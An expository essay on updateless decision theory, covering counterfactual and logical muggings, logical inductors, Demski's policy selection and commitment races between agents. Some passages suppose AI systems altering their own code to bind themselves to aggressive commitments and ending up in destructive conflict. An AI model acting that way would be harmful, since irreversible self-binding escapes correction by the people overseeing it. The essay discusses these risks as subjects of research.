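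We can infer very little about an agent's prior from its present credences alone. *Superconditioning* (Huttegger 2024) builds on a result by Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell about when conditioning could have led from one credence function to another. If there are finitely many possibilities and no limit on what the evidence might have been, any prior that gave some probability to everything the agent still thinks possible could have led to its present credences. Huttegger extends the result to sets of credence functions that an agent might come to have. A single prior could have led to all of them only if it fits a general form of the reflection principle, which ties present credences to expected future ones. So knowing what the agent would have believed after other evidence helps narrow down its prior.

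Asking what an agent would believe if it lacked some piece of evidence can fail to reveal its standards for judging evidence, because those standards might also be different without that evidence. Meacham repeats an example from Patrick Maher in which an author knows that her work is popular and takes this as a sign that it is important. If her work weren't popular, she would not think that popularity was a sign of importance.

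Some evidence is also hard to state. Titelbaum discusses Richard Jeffrey's example of someone who looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. Her credences that it is green, blue or violet change from 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 to 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, although she couldn't say exactly what she saw. She can still undo the change if she remembers its size. For example, the odds of green to violet rose from 3:4 to 14:1, a factor of about 18.7, so she can divide the new odds by that factor to recover the old ones. She can't do this if she remembers only that the cloth looked greenish.

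The likelihoods cause a deeper problem. The agent knows that surveys find copper 80% of the time because it has records of earlier surveys. Those records are also evidence, and to remove them the agent needs the probability it would have given to a positive survey before it knew anything about surveys. But that probability is part of the ur-prior it is trying to recover. Dividing out likelihoods can therefore remove particular pieces of evidence, but it can't recover the ur-prior unless the agent gets those initial probabilities some other way.

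It is also not always clear what counts as evidence. On one account that Meacham mentions, evidence is the strongest proposition the agent is certain of. On Lewis's account, it is the set of possibilities compatible with the agent's present experiences and memories. On either account, an agent may have evidence as soon as it exists. Suppose engineers run both copper tests themselves and build a robot with a credence of 0.9 in copper. The robot should go back to 3/11 if that credence counts as inherited evidence, but keep 0.9 if it counts as part of the robot's standards.

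The same choice arises for the agent that will exist only if it plants flowers. If its existence counts as evidence, its ur-prior leaves open whether anyone ever runs it, and it can choose to plant the flowers. If its existence is part of the background, it will refuse.

A reconstructed prior can at least include possibilities the agent had not thought of when it was created. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose that updateless agents revise their priors when they become aware of new possibilities, and then re-evaluate their plans.

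### When the ur-prior is a range

If neither lengths nor volumes are the right way to divide up the cubes, the agent might decline to choose between them and represent its ur-prior as a set of distributions, whose probabilities for a small cube cover every value from 1/8 to 1/2. Under maximality, a common decision rule for such sets, the agent must reject a policy only if some other policy is better according to every distribution in the set.

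With Omega's cube, this settles what to do when the prize is below $100 or above $700. In between, the agent may pay or refuse, and raising the prize from $500 to $510 doesn't change that. Even after measuring the cube and finding it large, an updateless agent gives the small-cube branch anywhere from 1/7 to 1 times the weight of the large-cube branch.

Comparing whole policies can reduce the indecision. Suppose the prize in Omega's offer is $600, and Omega also makes a reverse offer. If the cube is small, Omega asks for $100, and if the cube is large, Omega pays $60 to an agent that would have paid the $100 had the cube been small.

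| Policy | Value if a small cube has probability 1/8 | Value if a small cube has probability 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay only for a large cube | −$12.50 | $250 |
| Pay only for a small cube | $40 | −$20 |
| Pay in both cases | $27.50 | $230 |
| Refuse in both cases | $0 | $0 |

Each offer is good under some distributions in the set and bad under others, so an agent that considered the offers one at a time could refuse both. But paying in both cases is better than refusing in both under every distribution in the set. An agent that compares complete policies therefore rules out refusing both, but still has to choose among the other three policies.

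The agent could use a stricter rule to choose among them, such as picking the policy with the best worst case. It would then pay in both cases here, because it expects at least $27.50 from doing so. With only the original offer and a prize of $500, the same rule makes it refuse, because paying could be worth as little as −$25. The agent could instead average the distributions, but it would need weights, and choosing those amounts to choosing a precise prior.

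## How much mathematics should the prior already know?

Lewis's reasonable initial credence functions rule out only what is impossible. Every false mathematical statement is impossible, so an ur-prior of this kind already settles every digit of pi. Real agents know only the mathematics they have worked out or looked up, and Omega can use a mathematical fact they don't know in place of a coin. An updateless agent therefore has to decide how much mathematics to build into its prior, as well as which observations.

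### A digit of pi in place of the coin

In the logical counterfactual mugging, Omega picks a digit of pi so far along that the agent has no idea whether it is even or odd. If it is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, Omega works out whether the agent would have paid had it been even, and gives the agent $1,000 if so. The agent first learns of this when Omega asks for the money, and by then it can confirm that the digit is even.

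Before doing the calculation, the agent would have given each parity a probability of 0.5. By those beliefs, being disposed to pay is worth $450, just as with the coin, and being disposed to refuse is worth nothing. If the agent could have committed itself then, it would have chosen to pay.

But unlike a coin, which could have landed the other way, the digit could not have been odd. The agent found this out by computing more, without any outside evidence. Its probability of 0.5 reflected logical uncertainty, so whether the agent pays depends on how much computing its standpoint includes.

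### Why an ordinary prior can't be ignorant of pi

The usual rules of probability do not allow logical uncertainty. A theorem is true in every possibility in which the axioms are true, so an agent that is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must be certain of every theorem, however long the proof. "The digit is even" is one of those theorems, so an ordinary prior sets *r*, the relative weight of the branch in which the digit is odd, to 0. The agent then refuses to pay, even though it has not updated on anything.

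One possible solution is to leave the axioms uncertain too. Scott Garrabrant, who researches agent theory, tried such a design based on a universal inductor, a relative of Solomonoff's prior that starts out uncertain about which mathematical theory it is in. One part of the agent deduces mathematical facts. Another part chooses a policy that prescribes an action for every list of facts the first part might produce. Since the second part chooses without seeing the facts, it ought to be ignorant of pi.

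The design failed because a universal inductor can learn the digits of pi without knowing any axioms. A short program prints them, and a program that prints them with one mistake must be longer. Specifying one position among the first trillion usually takes about 40 bits, so the world with the wrong digit gets only about a trillionth of the weight of the world with the right one. At that weight, paying $100 makes sense only if the prize is at least about $110 trillion. Garrabrant concluded that universal induction represents uncertainty about which theory is true, not about what a computation will output.

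An updateless agent needs uncertainty about mathematical facts even when Omega tosses a real coin. To compare policies, it has to ask what would happen if its own program chose each of them. What a deterministic program chooses is a mathematical fact, so all but one of these suppositions are contradictory. Soares and Fallenstein pointed out in 2015 that an agent can't simply condition on a supposition with probability zero, and that nobody yet had a satisfactory theory of logical uncertainty. Their paper *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* uses graphical models and proof search to try to make sense of such suppositions.

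*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) calls the difficulty of reasoning from impossible suppositions technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. An agent also needs to answer only narrow questions, not develop a general theory of impossible suppositions. For example, it needs to work out how a predictor's forecast would change if the agent's program had a different output.

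### Beliefs that improve with computing time

In 2016, Garrabrant and several colleagues introduced the logical inductor, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before there has been time to prove or disprove them. It works like a betting market. Every statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price is the inductor's probability that the statement is true. A theorem prover keeps adding to the list of proved statements, and more and more computer programs join the market as traders. The inductor sets prices so that no reasonably fast trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

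Suppose the inductor kept pricing "this digit is even" at 70 cents for distant digits of pi. About half of those digits are even, so a trader that sold one share for each digit would gain an average of 20 cents a share forever. To prevent this, the inductor must lower its price to about 50 cents. Similarly, if no fast program can predict the distant digits, it learns to assign a probability of about 10% to each of the ten possible values. Once the theorem prover proves a digit's value, the price goes to $1 or $0.

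A logical inductor can also recognize patterns long before it can check them, such as that a certain program's outputs always fall within some range. It also learns to trust its later beliefs more than its present ones.

The inductor therefore supplies a series of priors, P1, P2, P3 and so on, each taking more mathematics into account. A distant digit of pi starts out as uncertain as a coin toss and is settled in later priors. P1 reflects almost no knowledge, so it would be a poor basis for any decision. A comment on *Two Types of Updatelessness* warns that getting full updatelessness to work well with logical induction is difficult at best and may be impossible. Another comment argues that agents will want it anyway, because an agent that can choose today to become one that pays in tomorrow's mugging should do so on ordinary expected-utility grounds.

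### Choosing a policy at an early stage

Demski's compromise in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* is to use two stages of the same inductor. The agent faces a numbered series of problems, and in problem *n* it has time to run the inductor to stage *n*. It proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the inductor to a much earlier stage, *f*(*n*), which might be the logarithm of *n*.
2. It considers a list of policies. Each is a program that takes the inductor's beliefs at stage *n* as its input and returns an action.
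3. It estimates the expected utility of each policy using only its beliefs at stage *f*(*n*), and adopts the best one. Occasionally it adopts a random policy instead, so that it can learn how the others turn out.
4. It runs the inductor on to stage *n*, feeds the result to the policy and does what the policy prescribes.

The early inductor may not have any beliefs about problem *n* in particular, because statements that mention such a large number can be too long for its market to have started trading them. The agent therefore asks how each policy would do in a problem *x* that has the same early stage. Writing *m* for *f*(*n*), it chooses the policy *p* with the highest value of

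E*m*[U(*x*) | *f*(*x*) = *m* and the agent uses *p* in problem *x*].

The policy can look at the real *n* later. The list of policies also has to grow slowly. If it grew too fast, the policy that looked best would often be one whose value the inductor had overestimated. With slow growth, a trader has time to profit by betting against overpriced top policies, which corrects the error.

In the pi mugging, the early inductor gives each parity about 0.5, so the agent adopts a policy of paying if the digit is even. By stage *n* it knows that the digit is even, and it pays. This works only if the early inductor can't yet compute the digit. Suppose *n* is one million, and compare two choices of *f* for digits that take different amounts of time to settle:

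| Stage at which the inductor settles the digit | Policy chosen at stage 1,000 (*f* is the square root) | Policy chosen at about stage 20 (*f* is the base-2 logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Refuses | Refuses |
| 500 | Refuses | Pays |
| 5,000 | Pays | Pays |

Stuart Armstrong, another decision theorist, asked in the comments whether the agent could instead look for muggings at the start and decide then how to respond, or resolve to ignore what it knows about the coin. Demski replied that the inductor's initial beliefs are too poor to recognize a mugging. Ignoring what it knows about the coin works in this case, but a policy can prescribe any response to information, which doesn't always divide neatly into what to use and what to ignore.

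The same method helps an agent that is more powerful than the predictor it faces. Suppose the agent again faces Newcomb's problem, with $1,000 in the transparent box and either $1 million or nothing in the closed one. This time the agent can run the inductor to stage *n*, but the predictor can run it only to an earlier stage *g*(*n*), so the agent can repeat the predictor's calculation and work out what is in the closed box. An agent that decides by its stage-*n* beliefs takes both boxes, since the contents are already settled. Over a long series of such problems, the predictor learns to expect this and leaves the closed box empty, so the agent gets $1,000 each time, which is less than it would have got with less computing power.

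If *f*(*n*) is small enough compared with *g*(*n*), the agent adopts its policy before knowing the prediction, and the predictor has time to work out what that policy is. At that point, a policy of taking only the closed box looks best, because the predictor will respond by filling it. How strictly the agent should follow this policy depends on the predictor. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% sure that the agent will leave the $1,000, the agent can take both boxes almost 5% of the time and average nearly $1,000,050. If the predictor puts in an amount proportional to its confidence, the agent does best by always leaving the $1,000.

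### How slowly should *f* grow?

A slower *f* lets the agent pay on easier digits and cooperate with weaker predictors, but the agent then chooses its policy using cruder beliefs. At stage 20, the inductor may have hardly any proofs to work from, and its prices may be inconsistent: "the digit is even" and "the digit is odd" might both cost 70 cents. Demski regards this as a real trade-off, because an agent that wants to be updateless about easier calculations has to take crazier possibilities seriously. Demski also calls the method "a dirty trick", since nothing in it determines which *f* to use.

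Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, suggested adding another level. The agent would run the inductor to stage *f*(*f*(*n*)) and use those beliefs to decide how its stage-*f*(*n*) beliefs should choose the policy. With *n* at one million and the base-2 logarithm, that means starting at about stage 4. Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on the subject, replied that extra levels give more protection against learning the wrong thing too early but also let a very ignorant early stage make more silly decisions. Someone also still has to decide how fast *f* grows.

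Soto thinks the problem has no general solution. Beliefs that include too little information are too crude, and beliefs that include too much are unsuitable as a standpoint. An agent can know exactly which information to include only if it has thought about the question for a long time, and so has already learned a great deal, or if it started with the right prior by luck. Soto therefore recommends studying human priors and the situations we expect to meet. Demski, at the end of *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, is slightly more hopeful. Demski would be surprised to find a principled way to choose the right stage, but would also be surprised if there were nothing formal to say about it.

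Demski also describes a problem, Troll Bridge, that no choice of *f* seems to solve. An agent gets 5 units of utility for staying put, 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 if the bridge blows up. A troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses on one of its random trials. If the agent could prove that crossing leads to 0, it would cross only on random trials, so the troll would blow up the bridge whenever it crossed and the statement would be true. By Löb's theorem, a mathematical system that can prove that a statement is true if provable can also prove the statement itself. The agent therefore concludes that crossing leads to 0 and stays, getting 5, although an agent that crossed on purpose would get 10.

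A slower *f* only postpones the proof, because any *f* that keeps growing eventually reaches the stage where the inductor finds the proof. Christiano doubted the argument and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's initial wealth were determined to cross. Demski expected the theorem prover to bankrupt that trader, but agreed that somebody should check. If the argument is right, more mathematics can make a standpoint worse even without a predictor.

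### What would Omega have to imagine?

A cut-off at stage *f*(*n*) treats all mathematics alike, although much of it is safe to know. As with the record of earlier coin tosses, whatever is the same in both branches cancels out. Suppose Omega asks for $1 if the digit is even and pays $2 if it is odd, and that a quick calculation gives a clue, equally often "odd" and "even", that is right 75% of the time. An agent that ignores the clue and is always willing to pay expects $0.50. If Omega leaves the clue unchanged when it imagines the other parity, the agent can do better by being willing to pay only when the clue is "odd":

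0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625

So the agent should learn all the mathematics that Omega leaves unchanged before it chooses a policy. But it is hard to say which mathematics that is. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* discusses this problem and quotes a draft report by Soto. To find out what an agent would do if a coin had landed differently, Omega can run the agent's program with a different observation. If Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin, the agent may calculate the digit itself and notice that Omega is lying. Omega would have to alter the part of the agent's thinking that does this calculation, and Soto sees no principled way to identify that part. A commenter answered that some part of the computation obviously does compute the digit's parity, so the idea is at least meaningful.

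But an agent can compute a digit in many ways, and Omega may not recognize them all. Suppose the digit is really odd, and Omega imagines an agent in a world where it is even. If the agent has a disguised calculation that Omega fails to alter, it still believes the digit is odd, realizes it must be in Omega's imagination, and pays. A second agent, which Omega deceives completely, refuses. Omega rewards the first agent with $1,000 and gives the second nothing, even if both would refuse to pay when the digit really was even.

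Omega can avoid all this if it doesn't know the digit either. Suppose nobody can compute the digit on Monday, but everybody can on Friday. On Monday, Omega estimates the probability that the agent will pay $1 on Friday if the digit is odd. On Friday, if the digit is even, Omega pays the agent $10 with that probability. If it is odd, Omega asks the agent for $1. Given Monday's beliefs, an agent that is sure to pay expects 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50. Omega never has to construct a world in which pi is different, so the logical mugging makes sense as a problem, though this version requires a predictor that knows no more about the digit than the agent does on Monday.

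### Calculations that no plan covers

*Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation. The pseudonymous writer Diffractor, who wrote the series on UDT1.01, explains why an agent can't foresee the results of its own calculations. Some observations are plannable, like the weather forecast in the umbrella example, because the agent can list them in advance and choose an action for each. But to choose those actions, it has to calculate things like the expected utility of each action, or how much its conduct in wartime affects the chance of war. The results work like observations, since the agent would have acted differently if they had been different, but they are unplanned because the list has no entries for them.

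Adding entries for these numbers doesn't help, since the agent would have to do more calculations to fill them in. The list is already large without them. Ten yes-or-no observations can come in 1,024 sequences, and it takes about a million numbers to describe how the agent's actions after each sequence affect what happens after every other. Twenty observations give about a million sequences and a trillion numbers. In Demski's method, the agent plans for what it will compute after stage *f*(*n*), but only reacts to what it computed before that stage.

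Diffractor would let the standpoint depend on the fact in question. To judge how an action affects a branch that is no longer possible, the agent should use the beliefs of its most recent past self that could have made a commitment and didn't yet know how things would turn out. For the pi mugging, that means its beliefs just before it learned the digit. These beliefs are much better than those of stage 20, and the agent doesn't need a single *f* that works for every problem. Diffractor admits to being somewhat confused about when to defer to past selves. The rule also doesn't cover an agent that has always known the digit, because it has no past self that didn't know it.

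### Updating on computations only

Some people conclude that an agent should not be updateless about mathematics at all. Vanessa Kosoy, who helped develop infra-Bayesianism, thinks that agents should keep a prior about physics but learn about logic. Such an agent pays Omega after a coin toss but refuses once it has computed a digit of pi. This distinction has some basis, because unlimited computing power would reveal every digit of pi but not which of several consistent worlds the agent lives in.

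In a discussion with Soto, a commenter favored this view for two reasons. The agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, which should limit the damage from commitment races, in which each party gains by binding itself before it learns what the others will do. The agent can also still cooperate in the Newcomb-like problems that people commonly meet. The commenter accepted that the agent would lose money in logical muggings, but saw no reason to expect many of them. If they turned out to be common, the agent could make special arrangements, such as building another agent that pays.

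The agent also seems to do badly against a weaker predictor. If it updates on everything it computes, it will learn what the predictor put in the closed box and take both boxes. It could skip the calculation, but then it would have a reason to avoid thinking after all.

Soto has two objections to drawing the line between computations and observations. The first is that the line isn't sharp. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that no clear boundary separates truths of logic and meaning from truths about the world. What an agent learns may likewise be partly computational and partly empirical. The commenter replied that one can define the agent precisely, as updateless about sensory input but updating on its internal calculations. Such an agent might pay after reading the digit's parity on a calculator's screen, then refuse after checking the result in its head. That is odd but not incoherent,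 and Soto grants that the blurred line may not matter in practice.

Soto's second objection is that other agents may not draw the line in the same place. If Soto were sure that everyone else would give up the advantages of being updateless about logic, Soto would do the same. But agents that start with different priors may make commitments before their beliefs converge, and an agent that updates on all its computations could then be at a disadvantage. Soto thinks situations equivalent to the logical mugging might be common in bargaining. The commenter asked for a realistic example, but Soto did not give one in that discussion.

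A card game in *Embedded Agency* shows how this could happen without Omega. Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to the other player. When the card is low, she is tempted to show it. But if she shows every low card, hiding a card will reveal that it is high. To keep her high cards secret, she has to hide her low ones too, giving something up in the low-card branch for the sake of the high-card one. A negotiator whose secret was the result of a calculation, such as the lowest price it could accept, would be in a similar position.

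Soto also doubts that special arrangements would help much, since the agent would have to make them before thinking much about the problem and might choose badly. The commenter was willing to accept some losses. Without better evidence of how often such bargaining problems occur, it is hard to say whether those losses would exceed the ones from letting very crude beliefs choose the agent's policy.

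### Why should an impossible world count?

Stastny thinks a prior that gives weight to impossible worlds needs a justification from outside the updateless rule. An agent that knows the digit can argue that the world in which Omega hands over the prize is impossible, so it should not pay. As with the coin, one possible justification is that the agent might be in a simulation. Another is that there may be a real world in which Omega made the opposite bet, asking for money when the digit is odd and paying when it is even, so the agent's choice here affects what happens there. Stastny notes that this second justification fails when a fixed rule determines which mathematical fact matters.

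In the discussion of *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, someone proposed treating the digit as an ordinary empirical matter. The agent might have miscalculated, and the digit might really be odd. If the probability of that is ε, the expected value of paying is ε × $1,000 − (1 − ε) × $100, which is positive only if ε is above 1/11 (about 9%). This might persuade an agent that calculated the digit in a hurry, but it gives an agent that has checked the digit carefully no reason to pay.

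Another participant pointed out that even causal decision theory considers impossible worlds. An agent in a deterministic universe compares its options by imagining itself taking actions it was never going to take. The comparison is only partly fair, because a deliberating agent doesn't yet know which of its options are impossible, while the agent in the pi mugging already knows that the digit isn't odd. Dai, who also took part, thought it unclear what metaphysics suits updatelessness about logic. Updatelessness about observations at least fits well with the view that other possible worlds are real.

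A commenter on Stastny's essay suggested treating the problem as a negotiation among three agents. O knows the hundredth digit of pi is odd, E believes it is even, and U doesn't know. O has no reason to care about E, who can't exist. But U has to take both O and E seriously, and O has reason to take U seriously, so O may honor an agreement that U would have made on E's behalf. This argument is most persuasive if O used to be U and remembers not knowing the digit. If O has always known it, U is another hypothetical agent, and O still needs a reason to care what U would have wanted.

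## What does committing early gain, and what does it cost?

An agent that chooses its policy before it knows a digit of pi, or the result of a coin toss, can collect Omega's prize. But it also knows less about everything else when it chooses. How much it loses from that ignorance depends on how well it can plan.

### When committing early costs nothing

Suppose first that the agent trusts its prior, can consider every possible policy and can work out the value of each. According to that prior, committing today is then never worse than committing next year. If the agent waits, it will learn some things and react to them in some way, and that whole pattern of reactions is itself a policy. Since the policy is already on today's list, the agent can choose it now, or choose a better one if there is one. (This assumes that nobody rewards or punishes the agent for the date of its decision.)

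An early commitment also doesn't stop the agent from learning. The agent can commit to a policy of studying medicine for ten years and then prescribing whatever the evidence favors.

*Bayesian Elicitation* (2019) proves a related result about games in which a receiver acts on messages from a better-informed sender. If the receiver can't commit to how it will respond, learning more before the game can lower its expected payoff, because the sender may then reveal less. A receiver that can commit is never worse off on average for learning more, because it could still commit to the responses it would have chosen without the extra information, and the sender would then behave the same way. Unlike the agent in counterfactual mugging, this receiver can learn first and commit afterward, as long as it commits before the sender speaks.

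Committing early becomes a disadvantage when the agent can't consider every policy. An agent that will see ten yes-or-no observations and then choose between two actions has 2^1,024 policies, a number with 309 digits. It will have to ignore nearly all of them, perhaps including the best. It may also lack the concepts to describe some policies, just as nobody in 1900 could have planned for nuclear fission.

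The agent may also have reason to distrust its prior. An ideal agent's prior would already account for such doubts, but a real agent may know that its probabilities are rough and not know how to correct them until it has learned more.

### Is the trade-off avoidable?

In 2024, Soto argued that real agents can't fully combine the benefits of learning with those of commitment. Knowing the trillionth digit of pi might help an agent with other mathematics, but if it lets its choices depend on the digit, it will refuse to pay in the logical mugging. The same problem arises for every other fact. An agent can let its choices depend on some facts and not others, so there are endless intermediate cases between complete updatelessness and ordinary updating. These cases don't form a single scale, since one agent might update only on physics and another only on arithmetic.

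The trade-off would disappear if the agent knew exactly which situations it would face. If it knew the digit would only be useful on a quiz show, it could plan to compute the digit there, answer the question and ignore the digit everywhere else. Or if it knew it would face only one mugging, it could commit to paying in that case and use the digit in all others. But Soto argues that agents usually don't know which situations they will face, or even which facts they might learn.

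Soto argues that if an agent learned everything and then decided which information to use, that decision would depend on everything it had learned. An agent that knows the digit is even will see that ignoring the digit costs it $100. The agent could instead follow a rule about which information to use, but it would have to choose that rule before learning the digit.

Yudkowsky, who devised an earlier relative of updateless decision theory, objected that being updateless doesn't mean refusing to learn or fearing information. An updateless agent learns by responding to new information as its past self would have wanted it to in that branch. It therefore never needs to stay ignorant, unless another agent deliberately punishes it for knowing things even though doing so leaves the punisher worse off.

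Soto agreed, and said that describing agents as scared to learn had been a simplification. The trade-off concerns whether an agent's actions should depend on a piece of information, not whether the agent should have it. The agent must use its prior to decide this, and no rule gives good answers for every prior. Another participant suggested that information could never hurt an agent that could always act as it would have without it. Soto answered that only a completely updateless agent has that guarantee, and such an agent is stuck with any flaws in its prior.

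Yudkowsky's reply is correct for an agent that can survey all its policies and has no reason to doubt its prior. But it doesn't help an agent with crude beliefs decide how long to keep improving them before committing.

### A model with four dates

In a simple model of how such an agent might choose a date, it can commit only once, and its policy can't account for anything it learns afterward. Committing at the first date brings strategic gains worth 100, from cases like the mugging, in which somebody responds to what the agent would do. These gains are smaller the later it commits, because coins land and other agents finish their predictions. Understanding the world correctly when it commits is worth another 200, and the agent is more likely to understand it correctly if it waits.

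| Date of commitment | Share of strategic gains left | Chance of understanding the world | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.5 | 100 + 100 = 200 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.7 | 80 + 140 = 220 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.9 | 50 + 180 = 230 |
| Fourth | 0.1 | 0.99 | 10 + 198 = 208 |

The third date is best. Waiting from the first date to the second loses 20 in strategic gains and adds 40 in understanding. Waiting until the third loses another 30 and adds another 40. Waiting from the third date to the last loses 40 and adds only 18.

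The best date to commit depends on how much the strategic gains are worth. With the other figures unchanged, the agent should wait until the fourth date if the gains are worth less than 45. The third date is best between 45 and about 133, and the second between 133 and 200. Above 200, the agent should commit immediately.

The comparison also depends on whose estimates are used. An overconfident agent might believe at the first date that it already has a 95% chance of understanding the world. It would then value committing at once at 100 + 190 = 290. Even if it expected that chance to rise to 99% by the second date, waiting would be worth only 278, so it would commit immediately. By the figures in the table, the first date is the worst of the four. If the agent put off the calculation until the third date, it would have better estimates but could no longer choose the first or second.

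The agent can do better if it can make its commitments at different times. Suppose half of the strategic gains come from a simple commitment that the agent already understands well enough. It can make that one at the first date and the rest at the third, for a total of 50 + 25 + 180 = 255. How much this helps depends on how many commitments the agent understands that well early on. Soto expects that a newly built AI system with our present knowledge of game theory would find a few commitments clearly good and a few clearly bad, and would be very unsure about most.

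### Commitment races

The strategic gains in the table shrink at a fixed rate. When other agents are also choosing when to commit, the rate depends on them, and each agent may want to commit first. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) explains this with the game of Chicken.

Two drivers head straight toward each other. A driver who swerves ends up in a bush and gets −20. A driver who keeps going while the other swerves gets 10. If both keep going, they crash and get −100 each. A driver who waits to see what the other does, and then chooses the best response, will swerve if the other is certain to keep going. Knowing this, the other driver can get 10 by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window.

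Suppose that both drivers must decide whether to throw out their steering wheels before seeing what the other has done. If a driver thinks the other will swerve with probability *s*, driving straight is worth 10*s* − 100(1 − *s*), which is better than −20 if *s* is above 8/11, or about 0.73. Two updateless agents whose priors put *s* at 0.8 will therefore both commit to driving straight, and they will crash. Neither will change its policy, even if it sees the other's steering wheel fly out of the window.

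Kokotajlo points out that an agent can also learn about another by thinking about it, so going first in this sense doesn't have to mean acting earlier in time. Once an agent has worked out that its opponent will probably be aggressive, it has a reason to give way, and an opponent that foresees this has a reason to be aggressive. So an agent may want to commit before it has thought very much. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. Demski describes two updateless agents in this position as racing to make the most uninformed decision.

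An agent that means only to defend itself can cause the same trouble. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve, after a little thought about game theory, to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, which is the outcome that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. Years later they meet, find that their definitions conflict, and go to war.

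The two definitions can easily conflict. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, and B can't use more than 60. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 62.5 and B 37.5, so that each gets 62.5% of the most they could have had. If A insists on 62.5 and B insists on 50, their demands add up to 112.5.

*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) gives a similar example. Two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, but verifying the other's commitment takes time, so both may lock in the demand before they find out. Each could add an exception for cases where the other has already made an incompatible commitment, which might seem safer. But an agent that expects others to exploit the exception by demanding more may prefer to commit without it.

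One objection is that intelligent agents would see the disaster coming. Kokotajlo replies that they would also see the advantage of committing first, which would push them to act before they were as wise as they could be. *The Commitment Races problem* also notes that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people today. But an AI system could bind itself far more firmly than a person can, by altering its own code. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is big, but gives a personal reason for caution. On first hearing of updatelessness, Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad that the resolution wasn't binding.

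It is also unclear whether agents that commit this aggressively would last. Soto compares them to gamblers who maximize expected wealth on every bet and tend to go broke sooner than those who stake only part of their money. Updating agents avoid crashes because they respond to what others have already done, but they may lose most of what they have to agents that exploit this.

### Ways to avoid the crash

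Yudkowsky thinks that commitment races happen only when somebody responds foolishly to an agent that seems committed. Suppose he and another person have $10 to divide, and the other person insists on $6. Yudkowsky, who considers $5 fair, would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other person then gets slightly less than $5 on average and would have done better to ask for $5. Committing earlier doesn't help, because Yudkowsky's response depends only on the size of the demand.

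This policy also limits the losses when agents disagree about what is fair. If A demands 62.5 of the 100 units and B considers 50 fair, B accepts with a probability just under 50/62.5, or 0.8. On average, they lose about a fifth of the total instead of all of it. However, the policy deters only agents that consider it before making their demands. Some may have already committed because they expected others to give in. Dai doesn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer into a general decision theory, and is less sure that a good solution exists. Yudkowsky agreed that nobody yet knows how to solve a basic problem here.

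A post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would not need to hurry to commit. An agent loses its chance to go first only when it looks at what the other side has committed to, for example by simulating it. It can therefore think for as long as it likes, then commit before it looks.

Each side will expect the other to do the same, so the post argues that both will make moderate demands. It also proposes a way to limit the damage if the demands overlap slightly. Suppose two agents each commit to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Their shares fall from 50% to 49%, then to 48% and 47.5%, and eventually settle at 47%. The extra punishment is meant to stop an agent from demanding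 70% in the hope of meeting someone who asks for only 30%.

An overlap of two points therefore destroys 6% of the pie. If both agents demanded 60%, as in the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, the same rule would leave each with 20% and destroy the remaining 60%. According to the post, superintelligent agents would guess each other's demands well enough to avoid this.

The day after publishing the post, its author gave the solution a 75% chance of working. The doubt was that an agent might accidentally imagine its opponent too accurately while deciding what to demand. Three days later, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. Suppose an agent makes an exception and gives in to opponents that committed to an extreme demand without knowing about the exception. This seems harmless, since the exception can't have encouraged them. But if agents reason this way, those that rush blindly into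 extreme commitments will do well, so agents will again race to commit. The author still thought that the punishment rule could keep a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

Another proposal would require a delay before commitments become binding. Each commitment goes on a public record and can be withdrawn for, say, one minute. Before the minute is up, each party submits a sealed final decision. That decision can depend on what happens to another party's commitment only if that commitment becomes final first.

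Suppose Alice commits to driving straight in a game of Chicken, and Bob does the same a second later, before he has seen her commitment. They would crash if both commitments took effect immediately. If there is a delay before they become binding, Bob can decide to withdraw his if Alice doesn't withdraw hers. She keeps hers, so he swerves, and they get 10 and −20 instead of −100 each. A further rule would let Alice make her decision depend on a later offer from Bob. He could offer to stop his car, publicly declare her the braver driver and pay her one unit. That would be worth 11 to her and −1 to him, so both would do better than if he swerved.

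The delay doesn't remove the advantage of going first, since Alice still wins by committing a second earlier. Bob might also refuse to withdraw to gain a reputation for ruthlessness. The scheme works only if everyone uses the same record and finds it hard to commit anywhere else. It might suit companies or governments that can agree on a common system, but it can't help agents that never meet and only predict each other.

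Repeated bargaining may also help. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, shows that patient players can end up committing to equal shares almost every time if each division becomes the default for the next.

### Agreements that depend on ignorance

In a commitment race, each side tries to gain at the other's expense by committing before it learns what the other will demand. But both sides can gain by committing together before they learn something that neither controls. For example, a homeowner and an insurer can both benefit from signing a contract before they know whether lightning will strike the house, but not once the house is on fire.

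*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), by the research organization Forethought, applies this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and to an intelligence explosion, a period of extremely fast progress in which AI improves itself. Forethought argues that some valuable agreements are possible only while the parties don't know who will benefit. This is a reason to doubt the common view that humanity should put off irreversible decisions until after an intelligence explosion, when it will know more.

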